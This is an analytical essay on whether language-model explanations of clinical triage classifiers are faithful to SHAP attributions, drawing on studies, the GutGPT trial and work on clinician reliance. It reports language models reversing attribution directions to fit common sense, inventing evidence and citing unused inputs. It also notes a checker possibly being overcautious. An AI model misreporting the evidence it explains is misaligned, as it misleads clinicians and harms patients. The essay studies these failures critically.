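A language model's explanation can be no more faithful than the numbers it is based on. SHAP takes the difference between the classifier's output for a patient and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. Readers often want to know what the classifier would do if one input were different, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP cannot be relied on to answer that.

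Suppose a classifier's output rises with heart rate up to 110 and then slowly falls. At 118 the output is still well above average, so heart rate gets a positive attribution, even though a slightly higher heart rate would lower the output. A second classifier could give the same attribution at 118 while its output was still rising. The attribution alone isn't enough to distinguish the two classifiers, because it depends on a classifier's outputs for all the other patients as well as its outputs near this one.

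Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Take any rule that uses attributions to guess whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. In the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which means a Youden's index of zero or less, no better than guessing at random. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method with two of its properties. The attributions must add up to the gap from the average, and if the inputs act separately, each must get the credit it would get alone. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to take many shapes, as ordinary neural networks are.

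SHAP might work better on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested it on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tables. The experiments did not include tree ensembles such as XGBoost, so they don't provide an error rate for a typical triage classifier, but trees can easily produce the heart-rate curve described above.

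SHAP may also divide credit for a prediction arbitrarily between correlated inputs. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, give the example of systolic and mean arterial blood pressure, which rise and fall together. LIME, a rival method that fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs for slightly altered copies of the patient's data, can give different explanations of the same prediction because it generates those copies at random.

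*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a hospital retrains its classifier and the new one is just as accurate, but the old one relies more on systolic pressure and the new one more on mean pressure. A faithful ranking must put systolic pressure first for the old classifier and mean pressure first for the new one. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot leave the two inputs tied. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ, which it then adjusts to fit experiments. At a correlation of 0.9, the unadjusted formula gives one input about five times the credit of the other.

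An explanation that ranks systolic pressure first may be faithful to this month's classifier but not next month's, even though their predictions are nearly the same. Grouping closely related inputs into one line, such as "blood pressure readings", would avoid a distinction between them that means little.

A hospital could avoid much of this by choosing a model whose formula people can read. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 models that predict infection after surgery. Forty were black boxes that researchers explained afterwards, most often with SHAP, and Sun, Liu and colleagues call for checks on whether such explanations are faithful. A readable model's formula shows the effect of each input, so there is no separate attribution to get wrong. Wang, Song and Wang note that in several recent anesthesia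 studies a form of logistic regression matched or nearly matched more complex models.

### When the text changes the numbers

The best recent measurements of how language models convey attributions come from credit, employment and education. Van den Bulck and colleagues took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets and had five language models explain each decision using its three largest SHAP values. They checked the explanations much as He and Martens did, using another language model to extract the claims. They reviewed 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

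| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Errors in direction matter most to a nurse, because they make a reason for concern look reassuring. Each text covered three inputs. If errors fell at random, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts would contain at least one reversal, compared with about 64% of GPT-4o mini's.

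In 86% of the reversals, the text presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. The two smallest models misdescribed more than half of all favourable inputs in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Reversals were especially common where the classifier had learned something surprising. In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these inputs correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models, did so 80% to 94% of the time. An asthma entry that lowers a triage score is the same kind of surprising input.

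Some explanations contained invented evidence. For a third of the students in one dataset, all three of the largest attributions pointed towards passing, although the school's hypothetical decision was to assign remedial classes. Two of the models then presented strengths as risks, in one case writing that a student with no failed classes had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced a person's data with the most common value among successful candidates, then based its explanation on the false value. It also cited some students' poor health as a cause, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used health. A triage system could invent evidence in the same way if it had to justify a low priority for a patient whose largest attributions all pointed to danger.

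Because certain inputs triggered the errors, some groups got worse explanations than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. As a result, the explanations got the direction of the most important input right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding sex from the language model would not have fixed this, because the error came from the years of experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps in faithfulness.

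An earlier experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this pull towards common sense directly. They gave four language models real SHAP tables about football matches, loans and students, and the models got at least 96% of directions right, about as many as human writers did. They then reversed every direction and the order of importance, so that scoring five goals, for example, might appear to hurt a team's chance of an award. In 15% to 31% of cases, the texts gave the original, sensible direction instead of the one in the table. A reader could not tell from such a text that it contradicted the table.

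This correction happens to be right when someone has tampered with the table, but it hides a fault in the classifier if the classifier has actually learned that asthma lowers risk.

### Attributions and causes

A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who mistakes an attribution for a cause. "Low blood pressure raised the estimate" is a statement about the classifier. Readers can easily take it to mean "raising the blood pressure would make this patient safer", a claim about treatment that needs evidence from trials. Experts make this inference too. Wang, Song and Wang write that SHAP identifies "modifiable intraoperative targets", although they also report that no prospective trial has shown that adding such explanations improves patients' outcomes.

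Deleting the asthma entry for the patient with asthma would raise the estimate but change nothing about the patient's lungs. Careful wording can help keep the estimate and the patient's condition distinct. "The classifier gave a higher estimate because of the blood pressure reading" is clumsier than "blood pressure increased the risk", but it limits the claim to the classifier's output, which is what the evidence is about.

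### When a language model explains itself

All these error rates come from comparing a text with a table of numbers. If a language model both sets the priority and explains it, there is no such table. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares a small language model, Qwen 2.5, with XGBoost at predicting kidney injury in 300 cases. When Qwen's prompt included SHAP-derived information, the input it named as most important matched XGBoost's 82% of the time. Its predictions were right 75.3% of the time, against 82.3% for XGBoost. The agreement on inputs cannot show that Qwen's stated reasons produced its answers, which the paper lists as a limitation.

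*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) examines language models' written reasoning about clinical notes and finds that the main errors are unsupported claims and omissions. Reasoning free of both could still have had no influence on the answer, so checking its medical accuracy doesn't establish that it is faithful either. A test like the one in *TRIAGE*, which erased the measurements that the reasons cited, comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The ML-first design has an advantage here because a hospital can check its explanations against something outside the text.

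### Tests a hospital could run

The simplest test is to compare every claim in the text with the attributions, as He and Martens do. Errors concentrate on inputs that behave unexpectedly, so the hospital should target these as well as sampling patients at random. It could list these inputs with its clinicians and check, say, 300 texts in which asthma lowered the estimate. If none has an error, the true error rate for such texts is probably below about 1%. This comparison cannot detect an attribution that misdescribes the classifier, or a false medical reason given for an effect whose direction is stated correctly.

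The hospital can test the classifier directly by removing the asthma entry, leaving everything else unchanged, running the classifier again and comparing the new risk with what the text implied. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying over SHAP for questions about changed inputs. A yes-or-no entry such as asthma needs only one new run, but an input with a wide range can need many. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes to ten inputs would move the output by more than 1%.

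This test can miss an input's influence when another input carries the same information. If the record also lists an inhaler, the classifier may infer asthma from that, and deleting the asthma entry will change almost nothing. Altering an input can also create an implausible patient, such as one with very low oxygen and no other sign of illness, for whom the classifier's answer means little. And the test does not show whether a pattern the classifier relies on is medically sound.

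A hospital can also give the language model a false score. For the invented patient, it would change the risk in the prompt from 8.5% to 30% and leave the contributions unchanged. The contributions would no longer add up to the risk, so a well-designed system should stop and report a fault. If it writes an equally fluent case for 30%, staff cannot treat fluency as a sign that the score is right. Catching the false score would not prove much about ordinary explanations, though, because a few lines of code can check the sum, and the language model could still invent reasons for correct scores.

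A hospital can test both the system and its readers by reversing the direction of some attributions in the prompt. Nurses then rate the resulting explanations alongside real ones, without knowing which are which. The test should use past records, never patients who are waiting. The system fails if it restores the sensible direction without saying so instead of reporting the attributions as given. If it does report them as given, and nurses find those explanations just as convincing as the real ones, the nurses' approval is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

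There is some indication that this would happen. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used another language model to measure how surprising the reasons in each text were, as a rough stand-in for plausibility. Reasons written for the reversed tables were not consistently more surprising, and for two of the four language models they were less surprising. But the scrambling test also assumes that the real attributions are correct. If they misdescribe the classifier, both sets of texts are unfaithful and comparing them will not reveal it.

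### Whether strict prompts and automatic checks are enough

A hospital could reply that the text only needs to be faithful enough, and that a strict prompt with an automatic check can achieve this. The evidence for that is fairly good. When He and Martens had five language models vote on what each text claimed, their best correction loop left 1 unfaithful text out of 100, down from about 30. Human writers also make mistakes with SHAP tables. Readers may benefit considerably from the text too. In *NEURON*'s evaluation, the generated texts scored 0.79 for helping people make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values alone.

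How the hospital builds the check matters. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge whether texts matched their SHAP values. On 50 test cases, GPT-4o agreed with people 96% of the time and passed one of the 16 inaccurate texts. Later, it wrongly marked as inaccurate a text that correctly reported a mushroom's lack of smell as a sign of poison. The reason is unknown, though Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training may have made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms. If a checker judges texts by their plausibility instead of their match with the SHAP values, it may reject the surprising statements that a reader needs to see.

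It is safer to have the language model only extract the claims and let ordinary code compare them with the table, as He and Martens do. Vague wording is still a problem, because if a text calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", the model has to guess which ranks higher. Most of the resulting mistakes that He and Martens found were false alarms, but they did not search for errors the check had missed. They relied instead on an earlier study by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which the same approach caught all 60 texts written from deliberately scrambled tables.

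Trying to make the text read better can undo the gains. When He and Martens added a language model that suggested smoother wording, and did not use voting, between 21 and 47 of the 100 texts were still unfaithful, depending on the model and set-up. Some of its suggestions grouped similar inputs, which changed their order of importance, or reversed the direction of an input's effect to fit common sense. For most models, the texts were also less accurate when they covered eight inputs instead of four.

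Sample explanations in the prompt help with style more than accuracy. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) reports that a language model follows such samples closely, which leaves little room for its own narrative and could suit a triage desk. In *Explingo*, however, GPT-4o's accuracy score fell from 100% with no samples to about 78% with three or five handwritten ones. Part of the drop occurred because the grader could not judge comparative words such as "larger".

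The reply therefore succeeds only for text that reports which inputs moved an estimate away from the average and in which direction. A good language model with a complete prompt and a check by ordinary code can write such text with few errors. Newer models will probably make fewer errors than those in these studies, but a hospital would still need to measure the error rate on its own triage data. Checking the text against a SHAP table cannot make it reliable about why a pattern exists or what would happen if the patient's condition changed.

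The remaining errors also matter more than their average rate suggests. If 1,000 patients a year had an asthma entry that lowered their estimate, and a language model misreported the direction of that effect in 6% to 20% of cases, 60 to 200 of them would have a misleading explanation unless the check caught the error. An explanation that reports the direction correctly will sometimes read oddly, but the hospital has to leave it unchanged, because the odd sentence may be the nurse's only sign that the classifier has learned something dangerous.

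## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

The fourth premise of the argument for ML-first is that clinicians decide better with the classifier's reasons than without them. A nurse who reads that recorded asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk may spot the problem and overrule the classifier, or may miss it. To test the premise, researchers have to watch clinicians make decisions with and without the explanation, including cases where the classifier's advice is wrong. Comparing the explanation with its SHAP table cannot test it.

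### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two probabilities describe how close a clinician comes to this: r, the chance of a right decision after right advice, and w, the chance of following wrong advice. An ideal explanation would raise r and lower w. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes w high. A clinician who ignores the machine keeps w low but loses the benefit of good advice.

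Trust, satisfaction and ease of use are easier to measure than appropriate reliance, because a questionnaire is enough, but they are not the same thing. A clinician who trusts a tool more will probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad, so higher trust could mean better or worse decisions. Satisfaction is no better a guide to decision quality. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict what the model would do.

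### When more agreement helps

Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right. If the clinician has two options, such as escalating a patient or not, the share of right decisions is

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

The first term covers right advice that leads to a right decision, and the second covers wrong advice that the clinician rejects. With more than two options, the second term overstates how often clinicians decide correctly, because a nurse could reject a wrong ESI level 4 and choose an equally wrong level 2.

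Suppose an explanation makes clinicians readier to agree, so that r rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and w from 0.50 to 0.70. Accuracy goes up by 0.05 where the advice is right and down by 0.20 where it is wrong. The explanation helps overall only if

0.05 · a > 0.20 · (1 − a)

which means that a must exceed 0.80.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
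| 70% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 88.5% |

The same explanation can therefore improve decisions when the classifier is good and worsen them when it is mediocre. An improvement found with one classifier is weak evidence of what will happen with another whose error rate is different.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most in triage. The share of right advice is the classifier's sensitivity among critically ill patients and its specificity among all others, and the explanation has to pass the 80% test separately for each group. If 40 of 1,000 patients are critically ill, a classifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% gives the right advice for 94% of patients overall, but for only 70% of the critically ill.

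| Per 1,000 patients | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients missed | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 115.2 | 79.2 |

With the explanation, nurses make 36 fewer unnecessary escalations but miss one more critically ill patient, for a net reduction of 35 errors. A hospital should accept this trade-off if it considers a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, but not if it considers a miss fifty times as bad. These values of r and w are invented, and a hospital would need the real ones for its own nurses.

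### The GutGPT trial

The experiment closest to an ML-first workflow took place at Yale and concerned bleeding from the upper digestive tract, where clinicians decide early whether a patient can safely go home. Researchers built a classifier that estimates the risk that a patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. They also built GutGPT, a chat interface that answers questions about the estimate and about treatment.

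In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) describe the classifier as a random forest, another method that combines many decision trees. At an outside hospital, it had an AUC of 0.92. The threshold followed a guideline that calls for identifying 99% of the patients who need hospital care. At that threshold, the classifier's specificity at the outside hospital was only 33%, so most patients who could have gone home would be classified as needing hospital care.

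Every team in the trial had a dashboard with the predicted risk, charts of how each input affected it, and sliders for trying out different values. The researchers randomly gave some teams GutGPT as well. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a language model to the dashboard and did not compare showing an explanation with showing the predicted risk alone.

The participants were medical students and residents (doctors still in specialist training) in emergency or internal medicine. They worked in teams of two to four around a mannequin voiced by a gastroenterologist in another room. The most senior member used the computer while the others questioned and examined the patient. In each of three cases, the team had to admit the patient, keep them for observation or send them home. According to an early copy of the trial's registration, trials.co's *Artificial Intelligent Clinical Decision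 Support System Simulation Center Study for Technology Acceptance*, each case lasted about ten minutes, during which the patient's vital signs changed. After a new random assignment, two further cases tested treatment decisions.

This experiment is closer to triage than most, because the teams had little time and had to decide how much care a patient needed. But the participants were trainee doctors and students, not nurses, and they had laboratory results that a triage nurse would lack. A simulation room is also calmer than an emergency department, as Rajashekar and colleagues acknowledge.

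#### Ease of use and intention to use

*Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) reports early results for 55 participants. Trust in such tools rose in both groups after the cases. Expected ease of use rose mainly with GutGPT, while intention to use such tools rose more with the dashboard alone. Chan and colleagues did no statistical tests because the numbers were small. A later conference abstract on 55 participants, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding on Clinician Trust* (2024), reports that knowledge of how to treat the condition improved in both groups.

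The trial ended in December 2024 with 106 participants, according to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah, last updated in March 2025. Of these, 52 had GutGPT and the dashboard, and 54 had only the dashboard. Their answers to questionnaires before and after the cases support the early finding about ease of use.

| Participants whose rating rose by at least one point out of five | GutGPT and dashboard | Dashboard alone |
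|---|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 21 of 52 (40%) | 9 of 54 (17%) |
| I intend to use such tools | 15 of 52 (29%) | 12 of 54 (22%) |
| Such tools will improve my work | 8 of 52 (15%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |

The difference in ease of use was largest among medical students, at 8 of 12 with GutGPT and 2 of 13 without. The other two measures did not clearly show the same pattern. Among residents, the median intention to use such tools did not change with GutGPT and rose slightly with the dashboard alone.

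#### Whether decisions improved

The two registered primary outcomes are attitudes to the technology and the number of participants who chose the right course for each patient. Only the second bears on the fourth premise. None of the reports from 2023 and 2024 gives the number of right decisions, so their findings on ease of use and trust are not evidence that GutGPT improved triage.

The trial may also have been too small to detect an effect on decisions. Its 106 participants worked in teams of two to four, which makes at most 53 teams, and each team made three decisions. The cases were also poorly suited to measuring w. The classifier gave the low-risk patient a risk of about 11%, the moderate-risk patient 78% and the high-risk patient 86%. No team saw a patient for whom the classifier was badly wrong, so the trial could not test whether GutGPT would have helped participants notice such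 an error.

Some of GutGPT's answers did not explain the classifier's prediction. Its instructions for sorting questions put those about admission under treatment guidelines, not predicted risk. When one team asked whether their patient needed admission, GutGPT answered no and added about 200 words on the guideline and an older scoring system. It never mentioned the classifier's estimate, although admission is the question for which that estimate matters most in an ML-first workflow.

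GutGPT repeated the dashboard's results reliably. The researchers asked it for the risk and the three main factors 20 times in each case, and all 120 answers matched the dashboard. Yet when a participant asked what had led to a risk of 11%, GutGPT listed three factors and described the patient as being at lower risk. The cut-off for sending a patient home was 10.5%, so the score was a reason to keep the patient, but the explanation pointed towards discharge.

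#### What the participants said

Rajashekar and colleagues interviewed the first 31 participants. Nine of the 16 medical students described GutGPT as very helpful or as a source of expertise, compared with two of the 15 residents. One student reported following its suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. Half of the residents who led a team said GutGPT's recommendations had not affected their decisions. People are poor judges of what influenced them, but the difference between students and residents suggests w may be highest among the least experienced staff.

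Residents tended to use GutGPT to confirm what they already thought. In one message, they told it that the laboratory results were normal and that the patient should probably go home, then asked whether it agreed. A question like this makes it easy for the tool to reinforce a mistake. Teams also asked more questions about a patient whose medical data could support either admission or discharge than about the other two patients, which is a sensible use of their time.

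Participants placed more trust in answers with citations. This is reasonable for treatment advice, because a doctor can look up the guideline. But a citation doesn't support the classifier's estimate for a particular patient, and a nurse could easily come to trust that estimate more because the advice is cited.

Nine participants found the charts hard to interpret, and one emergency resident compared the dashboard to the engine of a newly bought car. Another participant preferred the dashboard because numbers seemed more trustworthy than words. A language model can make a risk model more approachable, at least for people who find its charts confusing, but a simpler chart might do the same.

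### Advice that is wrong

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested how clinicians respond to a faulty model. HealthDay (2023) reports that they showed clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI input, as a baseline. In others, the researchers made the AI model systematically biased, and some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of its predictions.

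Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than with no AI. With a biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points below that baseline, and explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. Because the 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the standard model's predictions, most of it may have come from those predictions rather than the explanations.

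If explanations don't reduce the loss from biased predictions, these figures suggest that a tool would do more harm than good once its predictions were biased for more than about 28% of patients, since 0.28 × 11.3 is about the same as 0.72 × 4.4. If the model were biased against a smaller group, the hospital would still gain on average, but patients in that group would be worse off than with no model.

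University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have seen that the model was using the wrong part of the image, but their accuracy still did not recover. This weakens the hope that a nurse will notice an odd but faithful sentence about asthma. A sentence may be easier to notice than a highlighted area on an X-ray, but this experiment did not test sentences. The clinicians were also diagnosing from written cases, with no patient present and no queue, and busier conditions would be unlikely to make them check more carefully.

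#### Text against pictures

Kayser and colleagues tested written explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map (a picture that highlights the areas the model relied on), with a written explanation, or with both. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely, possibly or not present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the underlying classifier was the same, and they doubled the pay of the top 20%.

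Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding the saliency map reduced it, and the combination was more useful than either alone. Research on visual explanations alone is mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite one study in which they improved diagnosis by people who were not experts at the task, and another in which maps of suspected lung nodules made no difference.

Three radiologists also rated the medical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. This differs from faithfulness, which concerns the classifier rather than the patient. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice.

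| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI suggestion wrong** | Helps clinicians notice the error | Misleads them into agreeing |
| **AI suggestion right** | Confuses them and lowers accuracy | Convinces them and raises accuracy |

A medically sound explanation is therefore dangerous when the classifier is wrong. This matters for ML-first because a good language model can write medically sound sentences about almost any patient. If the classifier underestimates a patient's risk, the model can still truthfully list the normal temperature, the clear speech and the absence of chest pain. If the model had better medical knowledge, its explanations of both right and wrong predictions would move into the right-hand column of the table, and a nurse could no longer use the quality of an explanation to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

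The experiment has limits as evidence about triage. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports to justify its suggestion from the image, so they were closer to the free commentary that some hospital systems produce than to a text that reports only the ranks and directions of attributions. The advice was also only 70% accurate, which is low. With the invented values of r and w used earlier, readier agreement does harm at 70% accuracy and helps at 90%, so the same explanations might do better with a more accurate classifier. On the other hand, participants saw wrong advice in almost a third of cases, which gave them good reason to stay alert. A nurse whose classifier is right 94% of the time gets much less practice at catching its mistakes.

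Kayser and colleagues found that poor explanations helped clinicians notice errors, but in Jabbour's experiment explanations that revealed a fault did not help. One possible reason is that a false sentence about an X-ray contradicts something the reader can see, whereas to reject a highlighted area the reader also has to know that a sound model would have looked elsewhere. The sentence about asthma falls between these cases because it contradicts medical knowledge that a nurse has, but nothing about the patient shows that it is wrong.

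### Gains from the advice and gains from the reasons

Studies that compare a tool that gives explanations with no tool at all tend to attribute the effect of the advice to the explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* shows how large the effect of advice can be. Its 121 participants screened patients remotely for strep throat, a bacterial infection. They identified only 10% of the patients who had it when they used a conventional clinical rule, and about 60% when they had AI advice.

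Participants who received AI advice also received one of three kinds of supporting information: the model's overall performance, how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, or similar examples. Sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in every group, so giving people reasons for a prediction did not help them find more infections than telling them how well the model performed. The groups may still have differed in false alarms, and screening for a sore throat carries far lower stakes than triage. Even so, the result suggests that one line about the classifier's track record might help a nurse as much as a paragraph of reasons.

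Explanations may also change clinicians' confidence without changing their accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy. The paper presents clinicians' ability to separate their confidence from the model's raw accuracy as an advantage. In triage it would be a fault, because a nurse who is surer of a wrong decision is less likely to look at the patient again.

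The clinicians trusted AICare more when the features it relied on matched what they knew about the disease. This is a sensible check, and it would help them catch a classifier that treats asthma as protective if the explanation reported the effect correctly. But an explanation that reversed the effect to fit common sense, an error language models are known to make, would also gain their trust.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* provides some evidence on the other side. In this study, members of the public interpreted radiology reports with the help of AI. On tasks where both the person and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one. The paper's interpretation is that explanations lead people to reflect on their own judgement. If the same happened with nurses, explanations could lower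 w. But lay readers have more to learn from an explanation than nurses do, and they were not under time pressure.

On this evidence, the fourth premise is unproven. Advice from a good model improves decisions, and a chat interface makes a risk model easier to use, but no experiment described here shows that clinicians decide better with a written explanation of a classifier's reasons than with the classifier's output alone. The one experiment that tested written explanations on their own found that they led people to accept bad advice. A hospital that adds such explanations should not rely on them as a safeguard against the classifier's errors.

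### Changes to the interface

Several changes to the way a system presents its advice might lower w. The evidence for them is thin, and each has a cost.

#### Recording the nurse's judgement first

If the nurse enters a triage level before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation cannot shape that first judgement. If the classifier disagrees, the nurse has to change that answer to follow it, which may prompt a second look at the patient. In the AICare study, some clinicians saw the AI's output first and others gave their own view first, and the two groups reported similar trust. With 16 people, that comparison could detect only a large difference. It also measured trust, which can stay the same even if people accept more or fewer wrong recommendations.

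This remedy should add little work to triage, because nurses already choose a level for every patient. The system would only have to withhold its recommendation until the nurse had chosen. But a nurse who has committed to a level may defend it against good advice, which would lower r. Nurses would also need a way to skip the step for a patient who is plainly in danger.

#### Showing uncertainty

A risk of 9% and a risk of 1% both fall below a threshold of 10%, but a nurse should treat them differently. Showing the risk beside the threshold makes the difference visible and adds almost no reading time. The explanation can also list information the prediction leaves out. One of GutGPT's answers included the predicted risk, the cut-off, and a warning that the classifier could not use findings from the patient's history or physical examination and had only the first vital signs on record. A nurse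 who reads this warning can check the missing information for reasons to disagree with the prediction.

If a warning is always true and appears under every patient's score, nurses will soon stop reading it. A warning that appears only when something is unusual, such as a missing oxygen reading or a heart rate that has changed since the classifier ran, would be shorter and more informative. Rajashekar and colleagues cite research in which clinicians said they wanted to know how certain a model was. People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, so studies also need to test whether showing a model's certainty improves clinicians' decisions.

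#### Giving reasons against the recommendation

An explanation that includes only reasons for the recommendation gives a nurse no grounds to disagree with it. The explanation could also list the inputs that count against the recommendation, as the model in *TRIAGE* does. Jang and colleagues found that clinicians rated such reasons as more helpful, but they did not measure the clinicians' decisions.

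Reasons against good advice can also talk people out of it. Suppose they bring w down from 0.70 to 0.50 but also bring r down from 0.95 to 0.92. The change helps when

0.20 · (1 − a) > 0.03 · a

or when the advice is right less than about 87% of the time. For a better classifier than that, the doubts would cause more errors than they prevented. A hospital could limit the damage by showing counter-arguments only for patients near the threshold, where the classifier is least able to tell which side they belong on.

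#### Putting a picture beside the text

Of the remedies discussed here, only the one Kayser and colleagues tested, showing a saliency map with the text, has experimental support against over-reliance on text. For a triage classifier, the equivalent would be a small bar chart of the attributions next to the paragraph. A bar for asthma that points in the opposite direction from the others is hard to miss, and it would expose a sentence that had reversed asthma's effect. However, results from X-rays may not carry over to charts, and the Yale participants' difficulty with their dashboard shows that the chart has to be very simple.

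#### The cost in time

Few studies have measured how much time explanations take. In the AICare study, overall time remained stable, although senior clinicians did more active checking than junior ones. The first reports on GutGPT do not give how long teams spent on each case with and without the chat, but Rajashekar and colleagues planned to record this later. Their interviews leave little doubt that time matters. Seven of the 31 participants found the answers too long, and an emergency resident expected to use the tool only for patients they were unsure about. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the 200-word answer about admission takes 50 seconds to read, a noticeable part of a ten-minute case. Teams also typed about three questions per case, and some retyped patient data that the system already had.

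### Measuring reliance in a working department

A hospital could test whether explanations help its nurses by recording each nurse's first judgement, then showing either the risk alone or the risk with an explanation, chosen at random. Once the outcomes were known, it could group the cases by whether the advice was right or wrong and compare r and w between the two versions. It could also count how often nurses changed a right judgement to a wrong one, which a questionnaire cannot measure.

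The test would need many patients, because a good classifier rarely gives wrong advice. Detecting a rise in w from 0.50 to 0.70 with 80% probability takes about 93 cases of wrong advice for each version, or 186 in all. The classifier from the earlier example gives wrong advice for 6% of patients, so the test would need about 3,100 visits. If the hospital looked only at critically ill patients whom the classifier missed, who make up 1.2% of visits, it would need about 15,500. A department with 100,000 visits a year has that many in two months. Both totals would have to be somewhat higher in practice, because each nurse would make many of the decisions, and decisions by the same nurse are not independent.

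## Whether triage needs a written explanation

A hospital could let a classifier set the priority and leave out the language model. The experiments so far do not show that clinicians decide better with a written explanation than with the score alone, and faithful explanations take work to produce. Three criticisms support leaving out the language model, though they differ on what the nurse should see instead.

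### Reliability without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

The argument from such cases starts from the premise that doctors are often more certain that a treatment works than why it works. A classifier's associations also need not be causal, so understanding them does not tell a doctor what would help the patient. On this view, a hospital should ask for proof that the classifier does one specified job accurately. If it chooses a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will be harmed.

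Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. They also doubt the comparison with drugs, arguing that only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines because users of complex tools need to control how those tools fail. They add that explanations can make a trial unnecessary by exposing an implausible model before anyone tests it on patients.

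Both sides have a point about the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Nobody had tested it for deciding who gets care, but such a test would have endangered patients with asthma. Reading the model's rules exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk. This is a good reason for clinicians to examine a model before launch, but it doesn't justify giving a nurse a written explanation for every patient.

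Unlike a doctor prescribing aspirin, a triage nurse needs to know what information the classifier uses, because the hospital expects nurses to overrule it when they know something its inputs leave out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A fixed list of the classifier's inputs would protect nurses from the same mistake.

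### Explanations after the fact

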